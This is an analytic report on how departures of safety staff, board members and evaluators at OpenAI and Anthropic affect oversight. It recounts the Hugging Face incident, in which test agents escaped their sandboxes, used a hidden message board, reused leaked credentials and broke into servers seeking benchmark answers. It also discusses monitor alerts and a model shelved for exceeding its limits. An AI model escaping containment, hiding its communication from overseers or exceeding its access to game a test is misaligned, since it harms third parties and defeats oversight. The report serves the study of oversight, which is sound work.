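# Departures of safety staff, board members and auditors at AI developers and their effect on oversight

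## Who oversees safety at an AI developer, and how do they leave?

Developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, employ people to look for dangers in those models before release. Boards of directors supervise that work, and outside organisations check parts of it, usually at the developer's invitation. California and the European Union have added legal duties, but much of the oversight still depends on a fairly small number of people. They leave for other jobs, after disputes with their employers, or when their contracts end.

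Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in 2026. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported on 11 July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace him. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described the exit as the latest in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams at the company. Also on 11 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing were breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not work this out for another nine days. There is no evidence that one event caused the other, and the agents had first got around their restrictions in May. But anyone who read of Heidecke's exit that day could not tell whether it was a routine change of management, a quarrel over safety or a sign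 of a danger not yet public, or whether it would make OpenAI worse at noticing such dangers.

### The Hugging Face incident

Many of the later departures make sense only in light of this incident. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. An AI agent is a model that works through a long task with software tools and little human direction. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products so that the test would measure the models' full capability.

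According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in May. They left them in Artifactory, a service that supplied the sandboxes with software packages, and by 26 May some of them had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. A team inside OpenAI noticed both at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator rights over it, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers,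 that the leaders who handled the July response had not known about the message board.

A day later the agents got out again. They found another flaw in Artifactory, rebuilt the message board and, on 10 July, used it to share 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials that one of them had found in a public dataset. Over the next three days agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July, its investigators linked it to the break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

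The agents were looking for test answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the signals that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI wrote that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

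OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine it. Fortune (2026) pointed out in August that the examination covered only 7 to 13 July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

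### Safety staff

Safety staff are employees whose job is to study, test for or limit the dangers of a company's models. The company's managers hire them, pay them in salary and usually in shares, and can dismiss them. Before a release, safety staff run the tests required by the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set level. They also write the system card, the safety report published with a new model, and advise on whether to release the model.

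The influence of safety staff's advice depends on the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the risks and the planned safeguards. According to OpenAI's announcement of that version, the group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under the first version of the framework, the chief executive appointed the group's members for a year at a time, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the period. Safety staff can therefore advise on a release but not veto it, and the people who weigh their advice are mostly their employers.

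OpenAI has been revising these rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was replacing the 2025 text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee "may" look at the results, which leaves open how many decisions reach them. A companion document for regulators, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, commits the company to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, with advice from the group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate".

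Safety staff see the work directly, which board members and auditors mostly do not. They can examine unreleased models, read training records and ask the engineers they work with what went wrong. Much of what anyone else learns comes from them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes disclosure rules that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. Under these rules, researchers report cases of unintended model behaviour to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. If no researcher reports a case, or a safety leader sets the report aside, the case will probably go no further.

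### Directors

Directors have formal power that safety staff lack. A board appoints and removes the chief executive, and it can approve or stop a release if the company's rules reserve that decision to it. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the OpenAI company. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects some of the directors. Any pay directors receive comes from the organisation on whose board they sit.

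At OpenAI, the most important body for safety oversight is the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board, which can stop a model's release. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 and described its task as overseeing major model releases in an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee can also require the company to reduce a risk.

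Directors can ask for documents and question staff, but they depend on managers and safety staff for most of what they know about the models. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the rest of the world to judge developers by their "externally verifiable behavior and results", which requires outsiders who can verify them.

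### Evaluators and auditors

External evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or safety practices, usually by agreement with the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their purpose as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The developer chooses the evaluators and agrees with them on what they may see. METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, while other evaluators do paid work for the developers they examine. None of them can stop a release. They can publish their findings, but the developer often has a say in that too.

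METR (2026) disclosed in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the Hugging Face incident, that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI showed METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information about how they used and monitored them. METR needed each company's approval to disclose that company's non-public information. Access of this kind can still be productive. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

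An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the arrangement in September 2026, and Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* collected the objections. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argued that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and that auditors most need access to people. He also feared that evaluators who share an office and a Friday drink with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. These two points conflict, and it is not clear that any arrangement satisfies both.

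OpenAI signed its first agreements for embedded work in November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, describes the terms. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. In thezvi's view, this access falls well short of an employee's, and none of the four projects involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

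A safety auditor is an independent body that checks whether a developer complies with its safety framework or with the law and reports what it finds. A financial auditor is an accounting firm that examines a company's financial statements. At a company listed in the United States, a committee of directors selects the firm and the company pays it. The firm sees ledgers, contracts and possible liabilities and has no particular reason to look at an AI model, but it can refuse to approve the accounts.

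### The ways of leaving

People who resign in protest give a reason. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he cited concerns about irresponsible AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Such a statement deserves more weight when the person gives up money to make it, but even then it may not show that the developer did anything wrong. Vie McCoy, a researcher who left OpenAI in December, feared that people would end up living under the rule of machines and felt that the work at OpenAI was not helping to prevent it, according to Amar Ujala's Hindi report *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*. McCoy also wanted to work full time on a new campaign. McCoy's fear is a judgement about where the industry is heading and should not be read as an allegation that OpenAI had broken a rule.

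An ordinary resignation tells an outsider much less, because people also leave for money, for family or because they are tired. Someone who gives no reason may have none to give, or may have signed a contract that discourages giving one. A count of such exits is informative only when compared with normal turnover among similar staff, which outsiders seldom know. Moves to a rival are just as hard to interpret, since better pay and better safety practice can both draw people away, but the person's general expertise at least stays in the field. Many people moving in the same direction is more telling than any single move. Retirements and the ends of directors' terms are foreseeable, so their timing carries little information. Who chooses the successor and how long the seat stays empty are more informative.

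When an AI developer dismisses safety staff, it makes the decision and holds most of the evidence. OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 and said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. When Nolan (2026) wrote about the case a few days later in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, the three had not commented in public, and nobody outside the company knew what they had shared or with whom. Both sides in such a dispute have reasons to give an account that favours them.

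A company can also abolish a safety post or team, which may not look like a departure. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed the catastrophic risks of new models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An organisation chart would not settle the matter, because one would need to know who now runs the tests and whether they have the same time and authority as before.

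Outside organisations can leave even more quietly, when their contracts run out. Transluce and OpenAI have said they intend to hold a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. If it never takes place, nobody will have resigned or been dismissed, and there may be no announcement for journalists to find.

### What a departure can change

The most obvious loss when safety staff leave is knowledge. A person who has run the same tests on several generations of models knows which results looked odd and which alarms turned out to matter, and little of this is written down. But departures shouldn't be blamed too readily, because knowledge can fail to reach the right person even while everyone is still employed. In the Hugging Face incident, some OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board in May and others in June, but the leaders in charge in July still did not know about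 it. Evidence that a departure did harm would have to include work that stopped or a warning that nobody who remained could recognise.

A departure may also remove someone able to object. That ability depends on rank as well as courage. A director on the Safety and Security Committee can help to block a release, a safety researcher can only argue against it, and an evaluator can at most object publicly. The loss is hard to observe because there is no record of an objection that nobody raised. On 27 June somebody at OpenAI had to judge whether to stop the run, and a more insistent colleague might have changed the decision, but there is no way to check.

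Departures can also help oversight, because people who leave sometimes tell the public what they could not say as employees. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, later wrote, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in their access. Evaluators bound by confidentiality might never have mentioned it. His colleague Tomek Korbak, dismissed at the same time, says he had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The dismissals therefore also removed an insider on whom outside investigators had relied.

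## Which safety staff have left, and what happened to their work?

Since 2024, OpenAI has lost many of the people who led its safety work, and Anthropic has lost a few. The table lists the main cases up to December 2026. The third column gives each person's stated reason for leaving, or the employer's reason for dismissing them.

| Date | Who left, and from which post | Stated reason | What they did next |
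|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and joint head of Superalignment | A new project that mattered to him personally | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, joint head of Superalignment | Products had taken priority over safety | Joined Anthropic |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and alignment lead | To concentrate on alignment research | Joined Anthropic |
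| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness | His research would have more effect outside | Co-founded a nonprofit on AI safety standards |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety systems | To try something new | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Late 2025 | Andrea Vallone, who studied how ChatGPT responds to distressed users | None reported | Joined Leike's team at Anthropic |
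| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic | The difficulty of acting on one's values | Planned to study poetry |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI research scientist | Advertising in ChatGPT | None reported |
| July 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal, former leader of safety teams at OpenAI | None reported | None reported |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist | A long-considered decision, with no single cause | Planned to work on AI safety outside the large developers |
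| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems | None reported | None reported |
| August 2026 | Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics | None reported | None reported |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher | Irresponsible AI development | Public warnings about AI |
| October 2026 | Three OpenAI safety researchers, dismissed | OpenAI: breaches of its rules on sensitive information | See the next section |
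| October 2026 | David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead | A "broken" safety culture | Pressing for change from outside |
| December 2026 | Vie McCoy, OpenAI researcher | Fear that people would come to live under the rule of machines | A new campaign |

None of these departures was from xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Two of xAI's co-founders quit at about the same time as Sharma and Hitzig, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, but they were not safety staff. Safety staff may have left these three companies with less publicity. Journalists have followed OpenAI's departures for years, and its former employees often publish essays about why they left. A large company such as Google or Meta can also move people between departments without anyone outside noticing.

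### What the leavers said

Leike made the bluntest of the early complaints. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions. He resigned in protest, saying publicly that safety had lost out to products over the preceding years (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever, who ran the same team with him and resigned in the same week, made no comparable accusation when he left, although as a director he had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier.

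Sharma's reasons are harder to assess because he did not name a decision that Anthropic had got wrong. He led the company's team researching safeguards against misuse and other dangers, and he published his letter to colleagues on 9 February 2026. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* quotes his statement that "the world is in peril", which referred to several crises and not only AI. According to Tech Brew (2026), he also described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter shows that a senior member of staff was unhappy, but outsiders cannot use it to check whether a particular safeguard was missing.

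Hitzig, by contrast, gave a definite reason for leaving in the *New York Times*, which was OpenAI's plan to put advertisements into ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and worries about work, and she argued that building an advertising business on those conversations would give OpenAI an incentive to influence people in ways nobody yet understands. OpenAI says that it will label advertisements and that they will not affect ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig doubted that the company would keep these promises once it depended on the income. She had some grounds for doubt. Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* points out that Altman had dismissed advertising as a "last resort" only two years before. But her objection was to the business model, and she counts as safety staff only if safety is defined broadly enough to include the manipulation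 of users.

In the same week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Outsiders can't tell from these two statements whether her objection to the erotica plans played a part in her dismissal.

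OpenAI lost two safety leaders in July 2026, and their exits became public within days of each other. On 9 July, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that one of the company's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. This was Achiam, the chief futurist, as the Taiwanese journalist 莊 makes clear in *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌*, although "safety chief" sounds like Heidecke, the head of safety systems. News of Heidecke's exit came a day after Chang's article, and he was due to leave at the end of the month.

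Achiam had joined as an intern in 2017. He said he had thought about leaving for a long time and that the moment felt right. Part of his explanation, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026), was that someone could now work towards safe AI from outside the leading developers. Heidecke's reasons are unknown. Zeff, who broke the story for *WIRED*, reported that Heidecke told staff he was leaving after a reorganisation of the safety and research teams, but quoted no explanation from him. He might have disliked the new arrangement, or OpenAI might have wanted someone else to run it.

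Brundage, Robinson and McCoy each suggested that they could do more from outside, while Achiam said only that the work was also possible there. All four gave up access to unreleased models and internal discussions and gained more freedom to speak. Whether this helps oversight depends partly on who took over their work.

### Superalignment

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Sutskever and Leike, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. This was a sensible promise, because alignment researchers need to train and test large models and compete with product teams for the same machines.

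The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it within days. *Fortune* later reported that the team had never received the promised 20%. This is the best available support for Leike's complaint, because it concerns a specific public commitment that OpenAI reportedly did not keep, rather than a general impression of the company's priorities. The team was short of compute before its leaders resigned, so their resignations cannot have caused the shortage and may well have resulted from it.

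Schulman took over leadership of OpenAI's alignment work and left for Anthropic about three months later, in August. By then OpenAI had also lost the safety researchers Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov, according to Fortune (2024).

OpenAI continued alignment research after the team ended, spreading it across its research organisation. By the summer of 2026 the head of alignment was Mia Glaese, who was also a vice president of research. But OpenAI no longer had a separate programme with its own leaders, a deadline and a claim on a stated share of compute. Outsiders could have held OpenAI to the deadline and the 20% share, but after May 2024 they had no comparable figure by which to judge its effort.

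### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's usual term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Brundage, the team's leader, left in October 2024. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history on a personal website, quotes his view that his research would be "more impactful externally". In his farewell post, he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any of its rivals was ready for AGI.

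OpenAI disbanded the team when Brundage left. Its economists moved to the company's new chief economist, the other members went to various teams, and Brundage worked with Achiam on handing some projects to a new group called Mission Alignment. The work continued across these groups, but OpenAI no longer had a team whose whole job was to ask whether the company was prepared. Brundage later set up a nonprofit with Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, to press AI developers to adopt high safety standards, according to 莊. The nonprofit carries on part of the team's function, but without the view of OpenAI's plans that its staff had.

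OpenAI's Mission Alignment team began in September 2024, before Brundage left, with Achiam in charge. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, writes that the team existed to keep the company's models safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. Others connect it with OpenAI's broader stated mission, that AGI should benefit everybody. The second description better fits the projects the team took over from Brundage.

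In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved this team as well, after about sixteen months. It moved the team's six or seven members to other teams, without saying which, and called the change a routine reorganisation. Achiam became chief futurist, a new post in which he would study how AI might change society, with help from Jason Pruet, a physicist at OpenAI. He also worked on regulation with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs.

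How much authority Achiam lost is unclear. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that OpenAI had taken him off day-to-day product safety and that he could no longer review new products before launch. No other account of the team mentions a right of review, and under the Preparedness Framework the Safety Advisory Group reviewed releases, so the claim that he lost one needs better evidence. OpenAI said that the team's former members continued to do similar work. That is plausible for six or seven people in a large company, but almost impossible to check because nobody knows where they went.

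Achiam left less than six months after taking the new post, and OpenAI did not announce a successor at the time. By then, some of the work that Brundage had led in 2024 had passed from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment and perhaps on to the chief futurist. At each step, fewer people had it as their main job. As far as is known, OpenAI dismissed nobody in these changes. A list of resignations would include two names in two years but would not show that two teams had ended.

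### Safety moves under research

OpenAI's safety systems group was substantial in 2024 and 2025. Heidecke took it over from Weng in 2024, and Stan describes his responsibilities as alignment methods, systems that reward models for following written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. The question in 2026 was who its head should report to.

OpenAI seems to have begun moving safety under research before July. In the spring, *The Information* reported that safety now answered to Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, while security answered to Greg Brockman, the company's president. This account comes secondhand from *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an article on the minor website Intelligibberish, and deserves some caution. If it is right, Altman had already stopped overseeing safety directly several months before Heidecke left.

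In July, Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, replaced Heidecke on an interim basis and reported to Glaese, who reported to Chen. The reorganisation added a layer of management, leaving two research executives between the head of safety systems and Altman. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

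In the memo, Mark Chen attributed the change to OpenAI training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. He wrote that "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 that same week and, as Zeff noted, had acknowledged that the model showed worrying misaligned behaviour compared with its predecessors.

The preparedness team was next, although OpenAI denies disbanding it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), responsibility went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain.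 These descriptions are compatible, so the dispute is partly about whether the arrangement still amounts to a team.

Some facts are undisputed. The safety framework stayed in force, and OpenAI still calls it the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run preparedness, stayed but took on a narrower subject, the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI seems to no longer have a specialist whose only job is preparedness as a whole. Jain now oversees all the subjects it covers, but she also has to run the rest of safety.

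Few senior safety staff at OpenAI had held their posts for long. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an earlier head of preparedness, had left that role by April 2025 for an internship on a healthcare team at the company. OpenAI said then that it had consolidated safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, its main advisory body on releases, chaired by Agarwal. She left in July 2026, and it is unclear whether she still chaired the group by then. Within a single month, OpenAI lost both Agarwal and its head of safety systems, and moved its head of preparedness to other work.

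### The case for and against the merger

Critics object to the merger because the people who check the research now answer to the people who run it. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary on the reorganisation, argues that the structure matters more than the number of leaders who have left. If a safety tester wants two more weeks to examine a model and the research team wants to release it, Glaese is now responsible for both sides. She may decide well, but she has to weigh the delay against research goals she is also accountable for, and her own manager runs research. Jain would have to go over the heads of two superiors to take the matter further.

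The memo partly supports the critics. Mark Chen cited faster training and shorter release cycles as a reason to reorganise safety, but they could also be a reason to train and release more slowly. Somebody with no responsibility for research would have been better placed to suggest that.

OpenAI replies that safety staff gain influence by being close to the work. Mark Chen told *WIRED* that the company wanted safety to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A safety team that sees a finished model a few weeks before release can ask for patches or, in principle, object to the launch, but it is too late to influence how the model was trained. Taking part from the start may let the team prevent the problem. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and that many security departments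 have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports both sides. With closer integration, leaders might have learned about the agents' message board from the staff who already knew. But it is not clear that closer integration would have changed the advice on 27 June to let the run continue, and someone whose job did not depend on finishing the tests might have been more cautious.

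The two arguments concern different kinds of failure, and a company can guard against both by placing safety specialists in research teams and keeping a separate group that hears disagreements and reports to the board. OpenAI has the elements of this arrangement in its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The reporting line matters much more if Jain's staff need Glaese's consent to take an objection to those bodies. OpenAI has not published how many such objections there have been or what happened to them, which would be better evidence than the organisation chart.

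### Robinson's evidence

Robinson's resignation in October carries more weight than most because he knew from experience how OpenAI's rules worked just before a release. According to Financial Express, he worked there for more than three years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, the most advanced models of their time. He published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 10 October under the title "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", and repeated the charge that day in an American public radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

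Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, watching for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. The practice is attractive because developers cannot foresee everything users will do and may learn more from a limited release than from another month of internal tests. Robinson objects that it depends on failures. A company can learn from a chatbot that gives rude answers, but it may not get a second chance after an irreversible failure. He thinks AI systems have already become too powerful for trial and error.

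Robinson described the attack on Hugging Face as typical of an industry in which people work fast and with few fixed procedures. He also cited a more recent case in which a monitor alerted staff but did not stop a model. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* calls this a failed "kill switch". Monitoring a model and being able to stop it are separate safeguards, though companies often present them as one. An alert protects people only if somebody sees it, understands it and acts before the model does harm. In the Hugging Face incident, too, OpenAI had an alert in June, before the break-in in July.

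Although he had written safety rules himself, he argued that specific rules and new laws would not be enough without a change of culture. He wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several independent layers of protection so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also called for new research on how to control powerful autonomous systems, because he thought AI capabilities were advancing faster than the understanding of alignment. He said he had found it close to impossible to change OpenAI's thinking from inside at the speed the company moved.

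Both incidents happened, and OpenAI has described the break-in at length. Robinson's interpretation is that they came from a defective culture. Another observer could blame a few bad engineering decisions, such as leaving a shared service within the agents' reach. But his interpretation is somewhat more credible because he watched the same process through 12 launches and could compare them. He complained that the company could follow its procedures and still be careless, and nothing in the press accounts of his essay suggests that he accused it of falsifying any of the reports he oversaw.

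In a statement to Reuters, reported in NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. This addresses only part of the criticism. Robinson was asking whether the company finds dangers early enough, and stopping promptly after an incident does not prevent that incident.

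### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did have a recent example. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed on 28 September that the company had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The report came twelve days before Robinson's essay, and well after Heidecke and Agarwal had left, safety had moved under research and the preparedness work had changed hands.

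The September decision is strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI's internal checks had stopped working. Staff found a serious fault in testing, and the company gave up a planned launch of a major product because of it. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the charge of trial and error, because OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model. The company had already slowed work on an earlier model in August over its cyber capabilities.

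The decision is weaker evidence that the departures did no harm. OpenAI made it two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, when politicians and journalists were watching closely and a stock market listing was in prospect. A public failure would have been very damaging, and managers with no special concern for safety might have made the same decision. It is not known who recommended it or whether anyone in research resisted it. A fairer test of the safety staff's influence would be how OpenAI handled a model with a subtler fault when the company was under less outside pressure.

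A check on releases also covers only some of the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal OpenAI test and could reach the internet without a release decision. Robinson's criticism of how people at OpenAI work from day to day applies to internal testing, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra does little to address it.

In August, The Next Web had proposed testing whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or someone else would discover it. OpenAI's internal controls worked on this occasion, but outsiders relied on the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of the shelving to learn that the controls had been needed.

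### How many have left?

The best-known estimate is from August 2024, when former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety were still at the company. That would be a loss of nearly half in a few months. This was one person's estimate, and Kokotajlo, whose exit contract had become a public issue that May, had left in April after losing confidence in OpenAI's leaders. The figure also depends on who counts as AGI safety staff, which was hard to decide while OpenAI was spreading the Superalignment team's work across other groups. The estimate is useful as history, but by late 2026 OpenAI had been through more than two further years of hiring and reorganisation.

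OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how many safety staff they employ, hire and lose each year, so public data cannot separate the turnover of safety staff from that of other staff. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) and Expansión together name eleven senior people who left OpenAI or stepped back from full-time work in 2026, up to mid-August. Agarwal, Achiam, Heidecke and Bakalar had worked on safety or ethics. The other seven included the heads of marketing, revenue and the Sora video team.

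Four safety leaders among eleven departures may be a lot. Safety leaders probably made up less than a third of senior management, so going by these names, they left at a higher rate than their colleagues. But journalists chose the names, and at least one of the two lists comes from an article prompted by Bakalar's exit. There are also other explanations for the departures. Kate Rouch, the marketing chief, left to recover from cancer, and Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, became a part-time adviser because of illness. One of Axios' unnamed sources called the departures a long-overdue removal of leaders who had performed badly, while Axios itself attributed them mainly to strategy before the stock market listing. A source close to the company's leadership has an interest in blaming poor performance, but that explanation would account for salespeople and safety staff leaving together.

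Even an accurate list of departures cannot show whether a safety team has shrunk, because it leaves out hiring. A team of 30 that loses 14 people in a year would end with 16 if the company hired nobody and 36 if it hired 20, but the list would be the same in both cases.

Arrivals get less attention than exits. Leike, Schulman and Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026, and Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was appointed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September. Neither appears in a count of departures. Such a count would also miss the end of Mission Alignment, because the team's six or seven members stayed at OpenAI. If a team replaces everyone it loses, its headcount stays level even when nobody who tested the previous generation of models remains.

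## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in October 2026?

OpenAI says it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang because they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three believe the real reason was that they pressed the company on safety and worked closely with outside researchers. OpenAI has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot be sure who is right. The two sides agree on more than their public exchanges suggest, and the order of events makes some explanations less likely.

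### Monitorability

Korbak and Balesni specialised in monitorability, the extent to which people can follow a model's reasoning. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A person or an automated monitor can read these steps and may notice that an agent is planning something it should not do. OpenAI's staff used these records to work out what its agents had been doing at Hugging Face.

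The chain of thought made models better at mathematics and coding, and the view it gave of their reasoning was a lucky by-product. That view could disappear, because a monitor is useful only if a model does its difficult reasoning in readable text, and designs that move more of that reasoning into internal calculations may be more capable. A company that gives up such a design could fall behind unless its rivals do the same, so people who worry about monitorability want an agreement between companies and spend so much time talking to outsiders.

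In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on a paper that urged developers to preserve this view. Wang and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni of 8 October, describes the work each of them went on to do at OpenAI. Korbak investigated why monitorability had fallen in the class of models that includes Astra, the company's most capable. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment. Wang, who had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

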